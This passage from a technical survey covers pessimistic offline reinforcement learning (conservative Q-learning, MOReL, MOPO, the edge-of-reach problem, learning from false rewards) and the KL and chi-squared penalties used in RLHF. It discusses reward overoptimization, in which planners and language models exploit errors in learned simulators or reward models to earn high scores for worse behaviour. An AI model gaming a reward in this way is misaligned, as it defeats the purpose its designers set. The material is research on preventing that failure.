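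For reinforcement learning, the options are policies. Let u(π) be a high-probability limit on the error in the estimated value of policy π, and let α be the strength of the penalty, from 0 for none to 1 for the full amount. The bound becomes

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \min_\pi \Big( [V^* - V^\pi] + (1+\alpha)\,u(\pi) \Big) \;+\; (1-\alpha)\max_\pi u(\pi)$$

At α = 0, the bound includes the uncertainty about the least-known policy. At α = 1, that term disappears but the uncertainty about the comparison policy counts double, so the best α is usually in between. The comparison policy doesn't have to be optimal, so data that cover a decent policy well guarantee a result nearly as good as that policy, even if they contain no information about the optimal one.

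The bound for a learner without a penalty describes only the worst case, but Buckman and colleagues argue that such a learner usually won't do much better. In most real tasks, they reason, bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and the data leave the values of most policies uncertain, so the learner will probably overestimate several policies and select a bad one. This argument is plausible for typical tasks, but it isn't a theorem.

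They tested four kinds of learner in a simulated 8 × 8 grid, where one move in five went in a random direction. In one experiment, the dataset held 2,000 transitions, and the behaviour policy ranged from random to optimal. In another, the dataset grew from 1 transition to 200,000, and the behaviour policy acted at random half the time. The results, averaged over 1,000 trials, followed the pattern the theory predicts.

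| Learner | Method | Performance in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Takes the observed frequencies as exact | Good on random data, poor on data from a nearly deterministic policy |
| Imitation | Copies the behaviour policy | Good only if the behaviour policy is good |
| Uncertainty-aware | Subtracts a penalty that shrinks with more observations | Best overall, and close to optimal with enough data |
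| Proximal | Subtracts a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy | Somewhat better than imitation, but short of optimal even with much data |

For any action without data, the experimenters drew the naive learner's default reward at random between 0 and 1. A learner that looks for the maximum will favour the defaults that happen to be high, even though they weren't deliberately optimistic.

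They also trained neural networks on 500,000 transitions from each of four games in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. They tested only the proximal kind of pessimism, because they knew of no sound way to measure a network's uncertainty. The naive learner did well on exploratory data and badly on data from a near-optimal policy. The pessimistic learner matched the near-optimal policy and improved somewhat on more random ones. In Freeway, however, the pessimistic learner barely improved on imitation, while the naive learner came close to optimal when the behaviour policy was partly random. They ran only three trials per setting, so small differences in these results mean little.

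In both sets of experiments, Buckman and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by a small manual search. They acknowledge that a real offline learner can't tune the penalty by testing each resulting policy in the environment, because it has no access to it before deployment.

### Conservative Q-learning

The standard pessimistic method for neural networks is conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It needs no explicit measure of uncertainty. Instead, it adds a term to the training objective that lowers the values of actions the data seldom contain. In a common version, training minimizes

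$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[ \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \hat\pi_\beta}\, Q(s,a) \Big] \;+\; \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[ \big( Q(s,a) - y \big)^2 \Big]$$

The states and actions in the outer averages come from the dataset. The target y is the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so the squared term is the ordinary Q-learning loss. The logarithm acts as a soft maximum over all actions in the state, and minimizing it lowers the highest values. Subtracting the average value under the behaviour policy π̂_β pushes the values of recorded actions back up. The weight λ sets the strength of both effects.

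For a table of values for the three levers, with λ = 0.1, A's value at the minimum is about 0.63 and B's is about −0.03. C's value falls without limit because there are no observations of C to counter the decrease. The agent chooses A, as it did with lower confidence bounds, but these values are not lower bounds in the same sense. A's value is above its observed mean of 0.6, and B's is below the lowest possible reward.

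Kumar and colleagues expected this behaviour. They prove that, with a large enough λ, a closely related objective gives a lower bound on a policy's value, averaged over the actions it takes. The values of individual actions that are common in the data may still be too high. To simplify the proof, they assume that the behaviour policy has some chance of taking every action in each recorded state, which isn't true of lever C.

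In 2020 they reported that policies learned this way often earned two to five times as much reward as those from earlier offline methods. The method adds fewer than 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm. Its main difficulty is choosing λ. With λ = 0.01, the agent in the lever example picks B instead of A.

A fixed λ also keeps the penalty in place after the uncertainty has gone. In the lever example, the objective depends only on the observed means and each lever's share of the pulls. If the record contained a million pulls of A and 40,000 of B, each with the same mean as before, the agent with λ = 0.1 would still choose A, although B would almost certainly be better. Buckman and colleagues count conservative Q-learning among the proximal methods and show that such methods may never reach the optimal policy, even with unlimited data. Kumar and colleagues note that the λ their guarantee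 requires shrinks as data accumulate, so the remedy is to reduce λ, though the theory doesn't make it easy to know by how much.

### Does pessimism have a better worst case?

Xiao and colleagues challenge the idea that minimax results favour pessimism. They consider levers with at least one pull each, which leaves out lever C, and score each lever by

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{w}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

where nᵢ is its number of pulls. A negative w makes the rule pessimistic and a positive w makes it optimistic. With w = 0 the rule is neutral and picks the highest mean. They measure a rule's loss by how far the true average of the lever it picks falls short of the best lever's, averaged over possible datasets.

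For given pull counts, they prove that no rule can have a worst-case loss below a constant times 1/√n_min, where n_min is the count for the least-pulled lever. They also prove that every rule with w between the usual pessimistic and optimistic settings comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit. Pessimistic rules do badly when the least-pulled lever is much better than it looks, optimistic rules do badly when it is much worse, and the worst case covers both possibilities. A proof that pessimism is minimax optimal therefore doesn't show that it beats optimism. The upper bound is loose, however. With two levers, it exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, until the less-pulled one has about 200 pulls.

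The rules perform very differently on particular problems. Xiao and colleagues simulated 100 levers, with a true average of 1 for the best lever and 0.01 less for each one after it. Pessimism did best when 30% of the pulls went to either the best or the tenth-best lever and the rest were spread evenly. Optimism did best when one pull in 10,000 went to the best lever and the others shared the rest evenly, because the data were enough to identify the inferior levers but left the best one uncertain.

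Their simulations don't include a case where the neutral rule wins, but one is easy to construct. Suppose lever X has a true average of 0.7 and 100 pulls, Y has 0.6 and a million pulls, and Z has 0.5 and ten pulls. If the observed means match the true averages, the pessimistic rule picks Y, which has the highest lower bound (0.60, against 0.56 for X), and the optimistic rule picks Z, which has the highest upper bound (0.93, against 0.84 for X). Only the neutral rule picks X, the best lever. With rewards of 0 or 1 and sampling noise in the observed means, the neutral rule's expected loss is about 0.02, compared with 0.08 for the pessimistic rule and 0.14 for the optimistic rule.

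Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can come within a constant factor of the best achievable loss on every problem. Their proof uses two problems that are identical except that their two levers are swapped. The neutral rule minimizes the larger of its two losses, but on either problem, a rule biased towards the better lever can beat it by a factor that grows without limit as data accumulate. However, once the less-pulled lever has 100 pulls, the neutral rule errs less than once in a million times on these problems, so the theorem provides little information about losses large enough to matter.

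They do give two reasons to prefer pessimism. One is that it works with less complete data. A pessimist does well if the data cover one good lever thoroughly, whereas an optimist needs thorough data on every lever that is worse than some good one. Suppose someone picks five of ten levers at random, pulls those five a very large number of times and the others once each. Pessimism has a better upper bound on its loss than optimism with a probability of at least 99.6%. This result is about bounds rather than actual losses, but in their simulations the share of cases in which pessimism had the lowest loss also grew with the number of levers.

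The other reason is a different criterion, which weighs each loss against the difficulty of the problem:

$$\frac{\text{expected loss on the problem}}{\text{error in predicting the best lever's average}}$$

The denominator is the error a good estimator would make if the best lever were already known. For pessimism, this ratio never exceeds a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the total number of pulls, but for the optimistic and neutral rules it can exceed any such limit.

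This criterion gives less weight to a loss when the data contain little information about the best lever. It suits someone who wants to make full use of a record of good decisions. It is less suitable if the behaviour policy rarely or never pulled the best lever, because a pessimistic learner may then lose a lot and still score well.

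## Planning in a learned simulator that fails outside its data

An offline learner can also train a world model on its dataset and practise in that model as a simulator. There it can try any action repeatedly, and it may learn behaviour that isn't in the dataset. But the simulator is reliable only near the data, and a planner that searches it for high reward will tend to find places where the simulator's errors inflate the predicted reward.

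### MOReL and its halting state

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) build pessimism into the simulator. They train four neural networks to predict the next state, using the same data but different starting weights and a different order of training examples for each. For any state and action, they measure the largest distance between two of the four predictions. If that distance is below a threshold, they treat the pair as known and simulate it normally. Otherwise the simulated agent goes to an extra state called HALT, where it stays forever and receives a large negative reward at every step. They then train a policy in this altered simulator.

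HALT is the opposite of the imaginary state in R-max, which gives the maximum reward forever. Apart from errors in the known parts, R-max's model is guaranteed never to undervalue a plan and MOReL's simulator never to overvalue a policy, so a policy that does well in MOReL's simulator should do at least as well in reality.

The cost of this safety depends on how soon the best policy π* would need an unknown action. Let T be the step at which that first happens (infinite if it never does), and let α limit the error in the transition probabilities of known pairs. If planning is perfect and the agent knows how episodes start, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

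$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big] \;+\; \frac{4\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, values range from −10 to 10. The first term is 0.10 if the best policy first needs an unknown action at step 50, but 11.8 if it needs one at step 5. The second term is 360α, so an error of one percentage point in the known transitions adds 3.6. An online learner could shrink the first term by trying the unknown action. For offline learners, Kidambi and colleagues construct a chain of states in which the learner can't tell from the data which actions lead onward, and prove that any algorithm loses nearly as much as their bound allows.

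In the theorem, a state-action pair counts as known only if the model is guaranteed to be accurate on it. Agreement among four networks is weaker evidence of accuracy, because networks trained on the same data can all make similar errors when they extrapolate.

Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, many of them from simulated robots. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. MOReL averaged 64 over 12 datasets, compared with 55 for conservative Q-learning. In a separate test, they ran the same planner without the halting state. It did about as well as some earlier offline methods at first, but on three of four robots its performance could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement, once the planner had had time to exploit the simulator's errors. MOReL's performance kept rising almost steadily.

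MOReL could not make up for poor data. On a four-legged robot, it earned a return of 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy, but 1,001 with the same amount of data from random actions.

### Graded penalties

MOReL treats a pair as either trustworthy or disastrous. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, instead reduce the simulated reward in proportion to the uncertainty u:

$$\tilde r(s,a) \;=\; r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

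Suppose the simulator predicts a reward of 0.9 for an uncertain action, a well-known alternative gives 0.6, and λ = 1. If neither choice affects what comes later, MOPO's agent takes the uncertain action whenever u is below 0.3. MOReL counts the full 0.9 if the networks disagree by less than the threshold, and otherwise treats the action as leading to HALT. MOPO's agent will also go through a series of uncertain states if the reward after them is large enough.

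MOPO's guarantee requires u to be at least as large as the effect of the simulator's error on the expected value of the next state. The penalized simulator then gives a lower bound on each policy's real value, and the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy that stays where u is small. In practice, MOPO sets u to the largest variance that any network in its ensemble predicts. This variance reflects randomness in outcomes more than gaps in what the simulator has learned, so the agent may avoid an action that is well understood but noisy.

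COMBO, from 2021, applies the regularizer from conservative Q-learning to simulated experience. It lowers the values of simulated states and actions and raises those of recorded ones, and it requires no estimate of the simulator's uncertainty.

In Kidambi and colleagues' comparison, MOReL beat MOPO on all eight datasets from the hopping and walking robots, and MOPO beat MOReL on all four from a running robot called HalfCheetah. These results don't establish whether a threshold or a graded penalty is better, because the methods also differ in how many steps they simulate at a time. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that MOReL simulates up to 500 steps, while MOPO usually simulates one to five to keep errors from accumulating. MOPO's average was 37 in the 2020 comparison but 70 in the 2025 paper,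 which uses a later release of the datasets.

Graded penalties remain in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* (2025) combines MOPO's approach with PPO, a common algorithm for training policies.

### The edge-of-reach problem

According to MOPO's theory, a perfect simulator lets the agent find the optimal policy. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tests this by replacing the learned simulator with the true dynamics and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. Every penalty based on the simulator's uncertainty is then zero, so methods that differ only in their penalties become identical. The table gives average scores over three datasets per robot for MOBILE, a leading method that uses such a penalty, and for RAVL, the paper's proposed remedy.

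| Robot | MOBILE, learned simulator | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned simulator | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 85 | 76 | 85 | 88 |
| Hopper | 108 | 32 | 101 | 103 |
| Walker2d | 98 | 8 | 95 | 97 |

Sims and colleagues describe this as complete failure. That description fits five of the nine datasets, where the score fell by at least 84%, but the score hardly changed on two of the HalfCheetah datasets.

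The cause is the short simulations. These methods start each simulation from a recorded state, run it for k steps, and use every simulated step to update an action value:

$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

The update changes the value at s using the value at the next state s′. Suppose an agent on a line starts between −2 and 2 and can move at most one unit per step. It can get as far as 12 in ten steps, but no farther than 11 in nine. If a ten-step simulation ends at 11.5, the update for the previous state uses the value at 11.5. No simulation continues from there, so no update corrects that value. Sims and colleagues call a state edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it on the last simulated step but no policy can reach it earlier.

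The value at such a state is whatever the network returns, and overestimates there spread back to earlier states, as they do from actions missing from a dataset. The agent is therefore optimistic by accident and, unlike an R-max agent, never gets to check its estimates against the real environment.

To check this explanation, Sims and colleagues built a two-dimensional version of the line, with ten-step simulations of a task that lasts 30 steps. Performance rose for about 25 rounds of training. Then the agent began to aim for untested actions, and after about 160 rounds it was heading for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state and ignoring the reward. When the researchers supplied correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states the agent encountered, it learned the task.

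Errors in the simulated rewards can't explain the inflated action values on D4RL. In one Walker2d dataset, the basic method without a penalty produced values above 10¹⁰. With γ = 0.99, values that large would require about 10⁸ units of reward per step, but the simulated rewards averaged 3.96 per step, the same as the true ones.

Sims and colleagues suggest that uncertainty penalties had worked because edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the data, where the simulator is also most uncertain, so penalizing uncertainty also discourages visits to those states. On three datasets, the correlation between MOPO's penalty and their measure of the edge-of-reach problem ranged from 0.27 to 0.49. This supports the idea that the penalties helped partly by accident, but the correlation is too weak to show that they had no other effect.

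RAVL moves the pessimism from the simulator to the action values. It trains an ensemble of value networks, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state:

$$Q^{n}(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma \min_{i} Q^{i}\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

Where simulations pass through a state often, the networks have learned similar values, so taking the minimum lowers the estimate only slightly. At an edge-of-reach state their values differ widely, so the minimum is low. The penalty therefore applies to states whose values the agent hasn't learned, even if the simulator predicts them perfectly. Sims and colleagues add that the simulators for the main benchmarks are unusually accurate, so a learner may still need a separate penalty where the simulator is poor.

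They extend their criticism to MOReL and COMBO, but the experiment is less informative about those two. MOReL runs long simulations, so it relies far less on value estimates at the point where a simulation stops. COMBO's regularizer doesn't depend on the simulator's uncertainty, so it wouldn't vanish under the true dynamics. Anyone who knew that a simulator was exact could also run full-length episodes in it instead of short ones. The practical danger is that someone improves the simulator but keeps the short simulations, unknowingly removing the penalty that was holding the values down.

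### Exploring optimistically in simulation

A penalized simulator gives the agent little practice in places where the data are thin but the simulator's predictions may still be good. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization*, use separate policies for exploring the simulator and acting in the world. They train the first with a bonus for uncertainty, r + λu, and record where it goes in the simulator. They then replace the recorded rewards with penalized ones, r − λu, and train the second policy on this record, the original data and ordinary pessimistic simulations.

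In the ORPO paper's illustration, the dataset covers only a diagonal band across a square, and the high rewards are in the upper right, outside the band. An agent trained with ORPO, the new method, reached the high rewards and avoided the regions with low reward, while a MOPO agent never reached the high rewards. Both agents learned from the same penalized reward, but the ORPO agent was trained on simulated experience further from the dataset.

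On D4RL, Zhai and colleagues report an improvement of 30% over MOPO. The results for individual datasets are uneven. On random HalfCheetah data the score rose from 21 to 41, but on random Hopper data it fell from 32 to 9. On medium-quality Hopper data ORPO scored 30, with a standard deviation of 37, while MOReL had reached 95. Their table also gives MOReL a score of 17.8 on medium-quality Walker2d data, where Kidambi and colleagues reported 77.8, well above ORPO's 55.5. (In the original table, 17.8 is MOPO's score.)

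Zhai and colleagues also tried optimism in both stages, training the final policy with the bonus too. This version beat MOPO on some datasets, but Ni and colleagues note that it did well on random HalfCheetah data and worse on the other tasks. Exploring a simulator optimistically uses only computing time, but that doesn't justify acting on the same optimism in the real environment, where it can reduce reward.

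### Averaging over possible simulators

A learner can also average over the simulators that fit its data, without adding a bonus or penalty. In 2022 Ghosh and colleagues treated offline learning as a problem where the only hidden fact is which possible world the agent is in. The agent should choose the policy with the highest average return over those worlds, and the policy may depend on everything the agent observes after deployment.

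That last condition changes the value of an untried action. Suppose lever A always pays 0.6, and lever C pays the same amount every time, either 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. For a single pull, C is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should pull A. With 100 pulls, it can try C once and keep whichever lever is better, for an expected total of 74.75 instead of 60. The agent tries C for the chance to learn, without assuming that C is good, and would leave it alone if the expected loss from trying it outweighed the expected gain from learning.

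Ni and colleagues ran a similar test with two levers and 100 pulls. The dataset covered only one lever, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, the agent always pulled that lever. The averaging agent briefly tried the other lever, which reduced its total reward a little when that lever was worse and increased it much more when that lever was clearly better.

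Ghosh and colleagues' own algorithm departed from this idea by taking the minimum over an ensemble of value estimates, which made it conservative again. Ni and colleagues stay closer to the original objective with NEUBAY, an algorithm that trains 100 simulators, uses one of them throughout each simulation, and applies no penalty. The policy has a memory, so it can infer from its experience which kind of world it is in.

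Without a penalty, overestimated values become the main difficulty, and NEUBAY addresses this by running longer simulations. If a simulation runs for H steps, an error in the estimated value of its last state is multiplied by γ^H in the estimate for the first state. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.95 for five steps, 0.53 for 64, and 0.006 for 512. Long simulations also accumulate prediction errors, so NEUBAY stops when the simulators' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset. MOReL also stops when its networks' predictions differ too much, but it then assumes the worst outcome, while NEUBAY uses its current estimate of the last state's value.

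When Ni and colleagues stopped sooner, by lowering the threshold so that a tenth of the recorded pairs exceeded it, the average score on D4RL's 12 locomotion datasets fell from 80 to 23, and the values were again far too high.

NEUBAY's overall results are competitive on locomotion tasks but not the best. On D4RL's it averaged 80.1, against 83.6 for the strongest conservative method. On nine datasets from less varied behaviour the gap was larger, 64.7 against 73.3, and on maze navigation NEUBAY scored 28.8 while the best conservative method based on a simulator scored 64.9. Across all 33 datasets it set a new best average on seven, three of them by a statistically significant margin. Ni and colleagues group the datasets by the quality of the behaviour and how much of the environment it covers:

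| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

They also added penalties of different strengths to NEUBAY. On the D4RL locomotion tasks, a small penalty made almost no difference on average, and the largest reduced the average score from 80 to 57. Effects on individual datasets were large in both directions. A penalty raised the score on medium-quality Hopper data from 54 to 106, while heavy penalties sharply lowered scores on six of eight low-quality datasets. This comparison somewhat favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for it. They did this tuning in the real environment, which is common on these benchmarks but impossible for a true offline learner.

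It is less clear how much of NEUBAY's performance comes from adapting after deployment. Without its memory, the policy scored 76 instead of 80 on the D4RL locomotion tasks and did slightly better on the nine less varied datasets. Memory made a large difference only in the mazes, where the policy averaged 43 with it and 1 without it on the four tasks where NEUBAY scored above zero. The locomotion experiments are therefore better evidence that long simulations help than that adapting after deployment does.

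Pessimism can also work with long simulations. Ni and colleagues describe ADM-v2, a 2026 method that simulates entire episodes of up to 1,000 steps and performs strongly with an uncertainty penalty. Long simulations helped most when the penalty was strong, and very long ones could make performance worse when it was light.

### From offline training to live learning

Many agents continue to learn after deployment, and pessimistic values can then cause a problem. Undervaluing every action by the same amount does no harm offline, but once the agent starts acting, it learns realistic values for the actions it tries and compares them with the old, low values of the others.

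Suppose an offline agent has learned a policy worth 10 but values it at 4. During live learning it tries a new action and correctly finds that it is worth 6. Since 6 is more than 4, it switches, and its return falls from 10 to 6. Further training will eventually raise its estimate of the old policy's value, but until then the agent does worse than if it had learned nothing new.

Cal-QL, a modification of conservative Q-learning that Nakamoto and colleagues introduced in 2023, limits this drop by setting a floor. It uses the returns in the dataset to estimate the value of a reference policy, usually the behaviour policy, and the regularizer stops pushing an action's value down once it falls to that level. If the behaviour policy in the example is worth 7, the agent values its own policy at about 7 or more and has no reason to switch to an action worth 6. But the protection is incomplete when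 the reference policy is worse than the agent's own. If the agent still values its policy at 7 when it is really worth 10, it could switch to an action worth 8.

Cal-QL corrects the scale of the values but does not determine how much a deployed agent should explore. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvári studied this question in 2025 for problems like the levers, where a learner starts with a fixed dataset and then acts. According to Ni and colleagues, the study showed that optimism can be better than pessimism during live learning, depending on how many interactions the agent gets.

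The earlier lever example shows why the number of remaining pulls matters. An optimist needed five pulls to rank lever C below lever A, and lost 2.5 units of reward doing so. If C had yielded 0.9 per pull, switching to it would have gained 0.3 per pull. If these two outcomes are equally likely, a five-pull test is worthwhile only if the agent has at least nine pulls left, counting the test itself. With 1,000 pulls left, the possible gain is 300 and the possible loss is still 2.5.

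## Pessimism and optimism when the reward itself is wrong

The offline methods described so far treat the recorded rewards as correct and protect the agent only against gaps in the record. But the rewards can also be wrong, because a programmer labelled them badly or a designer had to estimate them from people's judgements. The default value then also affects how far the agent will go to pursue a false reward.

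### Good behaviour from false rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues replaced the rewards in standard offline datasets with false ones: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 for each transition, and the true reward with its sign reversed. They trained agents on these data with five existing algorithms. ATAC and PSPI use adversarial training to keep their value estimates provably pessimistic. The others were conservative Q-learning, IQL, and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from a target return and has no explicit pessimism.

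The table gives ATAC's average scores, measured with the true reward, on six of the 15 D4RL datasets.

| Dataset | Behaviour policy | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1 | 6 | 23 | 18 | 31 |
| Hopper, medium | 44 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62 | 87 | 77 | 77 | 73 |
| Walker2d, expert | 107 | 110 | 108 | 107 | 108 |
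| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |

On medium-quality Hopper data, agents trained to minimize the true reward did better than agents trained to maximize it, and twice as well as the behaviour policy that produced the data. They also stayed upright for 998 of 1,000 steps on average, compared with 457 for the behaviour policy, even though nothing in the false rewards encouraged them to stay upright.

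Two features of the experiment make the result look stronger than it is. First, Li and colleagues chose the strength of pessimism separately for each dataset and each false reward by testing agents against the true reward. Someone who had only the false reward could not do that. Second, when they used a false reward with the Hopper or Walker2d data, they deleted the transitions in which the robot falls. With those transitions deleted, ATAC scored 19 on random Hopper data even with the true reward, so the deletion accounts for much of the apparent gain there.

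The deletion can also cause failures by itself. On medium-quality Walker2d data, conservative Q-learning scored 81 with the true reward but between 1 and 15 with the false ones. With the true reward and the same transitions deleted, it scored 2. Its low scores with false rewards are therefore poor evidence that it depends on correct rewards.

Li and colleagues found similar behaviour in 15 tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a robot arm has to reach a goal. Under the negated reward, a failed attempt collects more reward than a successful one because it lasts longer. Yet on a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded in 92% of trials with the negated reward and 82% with the true one, while an agent that copied the data succeeded in 58%. The set-up helped here too, because they marked success as a final state in which the agent can remain forever and cut failed attempts off at 500 steps. They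 note that without this marking, the data would generally not favour success.

### Why the false rewards did little harm

Li and colleagues attribute these results to pessimism combined with biased data. A pessimistic learner expects bad outcomes outside the data, so it prefers policies that stay inside for as long as possible. They call this tendency a survival instinct. In effect the learner solves a constrained problem:

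$$\max_{\pi}\; V^{\pi}_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{the agent ever leaves the data}) = 0$$

Here r̃ is the recorded reward, which may be false, and V is the expected total of that reward under policy π.

The reason is that a pessimistic algorithm guards against every reward function that agrees with the data, including one that gives −R at each step outside them. Suppose recorded rewards lie between −1 and 1. A policy that never leaves the data then earns at least −1 per step. A policy that spends a share p of its discounted time outside earns at most (1 − p) − Rp. If the learned policy does at least as well as the first one under this reward function, then

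$$p \;\le\; \frac{2}{R+1}$$

If we ignore the error from having a finite dataset, the agent with R = 99 spends at most 2% of its time outside the data, whatever the recorded rewards are. Li and colleagues prove that strong enough pessimism has this effect for algorithms including MOReL and MOPO.

Staying inside the data leads to good behaviour only if the data exclude most bad behaviour. The theorem therefore has conditions on both the learner and the data:

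1. The recorded rewards, true or false, lie between −1 and 1.
2. Some policy never leaves the data.
3. The best such policy for the recorded reward has finite coverage, and leaving the data very rarely would gain it very little recorded reward.
4. The data have a positive bias. This means that any policy that nearly solves the constrained problem, for any of the false rewards under consideration, falls short of the optimum by at most about ε in true reward.
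5. The learner is pessimistic enough.

With high probability, the learned policy then loses at most ε plus a term that shrinks as the pessimism and the amount of data increase. It is also unlikely to leave the data.

The result depends mostly on the fourth condition, which nobody can check from a mislabelled dataset alone because it refers to the true reward. Li and colleagues estimate the bias by training agents on the three false rewards and measuring how badly the worst of them does on the true one. They also prove that the condition holds in some common cases. It holds if an optimal policy produced all the data, because staying inside the data then means acting optimally. It also holds if longer recordings come from better behaviour, which is typical when someone stops an experiment as soon as it goes wrong. For example, a hopping robot's recording ends when it falls, so the only way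 to stay inside the data for long is to keep hopping.

### Data full of bad behaviour

With a new record of the levers, the protection disappears. Lever A gives an average reward of 0.6, and a new lever, D, gives 0.2. The record contains 100 pulls of each lever it covers, and the observed means equal the true averages. The agent ranks levers by their lower confidence bounds and assigns the lowest possible reward to levers without data.

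| Levers in the record | Choice with true rewards | Choice with negated rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A only | A | A |
| A and D | A | D |
| D only | D | D |

When the record contains only lever A, reversing the rewards doesn't change the agent's choice, because A's lower bound is then −0.74 and an unknown lever might give a reward of −1. When the record includes D, the false reward makes the agent choose D, whose lower bound is higher, at −0.34. If A is the best lever, ε is 0 in the first row and 0.4 in the other two. In the last row, the agent chooses badly even with correct rewards. Li and colleagues also point out this danger for data biased against the user's intentions.

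The HalfCheetah result in the earlier table resembles the second row. Every recording of that robot lasts 1,000 steps, however badly it runs, and the mixed dataset contains runs with scores from about 0 to nearly 100, so an agent can run badly without leaving the data. Negating the reward cut ATAC's score from 92 to 41. More varied data therefore help a pessimistic agent when the reward is correct but can hurt it when the reward is wrong.

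A designer can also deliberately remove bad behaviour from the data. Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe transition from 16 safety datasets and ran ATAC on the rest without giving it the safety limits. It stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks, one of them right at the limit. The best specialized method for each task did so on seven. But on the four tasks that involved driving in circles, ATAC's costs were about three to six times the limit, so filtering the data is not a reliable substitute for a safety constraint.

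### The KL penalty as pessimism

Learned rewards cause a related problem in language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to score the preferred ones higher. Training then adjusts the language model to earn high scores. In the terms used for the levers, a prompt is a situation and a response is an action. The reward model is unreliable on responses unlike those people compared, so the language model's scores can rise while its responses get worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

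The usual remedy is to penalize departures from a reference model, generally the language model as it was before this stage of training. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where x is the prompt, y the response, r̂ the learned score and β the strength of the penalty. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. It acts as a rough form of pessimism, because the reference model usually produced the responses that people compared. Making a response far more likely than the reference model does means relying on a score with few comparisons behind it.

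*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r̂/β), where r̂ is the learned reward and β is the penalty's weight, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, an overestimated reward can make a very rare response common.

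Suppose the reference model gives some response once in 10,000 times, and the reward model wrongly scores it 1 while correctly scoring everything else 0. With β = 0.1, the tuned model gives that response 69% of the time. A larger β would prevent this, but it would also hold back good responses that the data cover well. Huang and colleagues propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the ratio itself:

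$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] - 1$$

The next table shows how often the tuned model gives a response with a score of 1 when all others score 0.

| How often the reference model gives it | KL, β = 0.1 | KL, β = 0.56 | Chi-squared, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10,000 | 69% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 3 times in 10 | Over 99% | 72% | 100% |

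The stronger KL penalty and the chi-squared penalty restrain the rare response equally, but only the chi-squared penalty lets the model commit fully to the common response, whose score is based on much more evidence.

The expected ratio also measures how wrong a policy's estimated value can be. By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), the average error in the scores of the policy's own responses satisfies

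$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r - r]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]\cdot \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r - r)^2\big]}$$

In the 69% case, the KL divergence is only 5.7, but the expected ratio is over 4,700. The mean squared error on the reference model's responses is 0.0001, because only one response in 10,000 gets the bad score. The inequality still allows an error of 0.69, which is exactly how much the reward model overestimates the tuned model.

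Huang and colleagues build this penalty into an algorithm called χPO. It changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. They prove that χPO needs good data only on the policy it is compared with, a condition called single-policy coverage that pessimistic offline methods also rely on. They cite a 2023 analysis of a simple class of policies, in which the guarantees for DPO and the usual KL-penalized training depend on the worst-covered policy in the class. Overoptimization thus comes partly from the algorithms, not only from too little data. The proof for χPO assumes that a single reward function explains people's preferences. Huang and colleagues also show that without this assumption, no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends on single-policy coverage alone.

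### When the reference model is only an imitator

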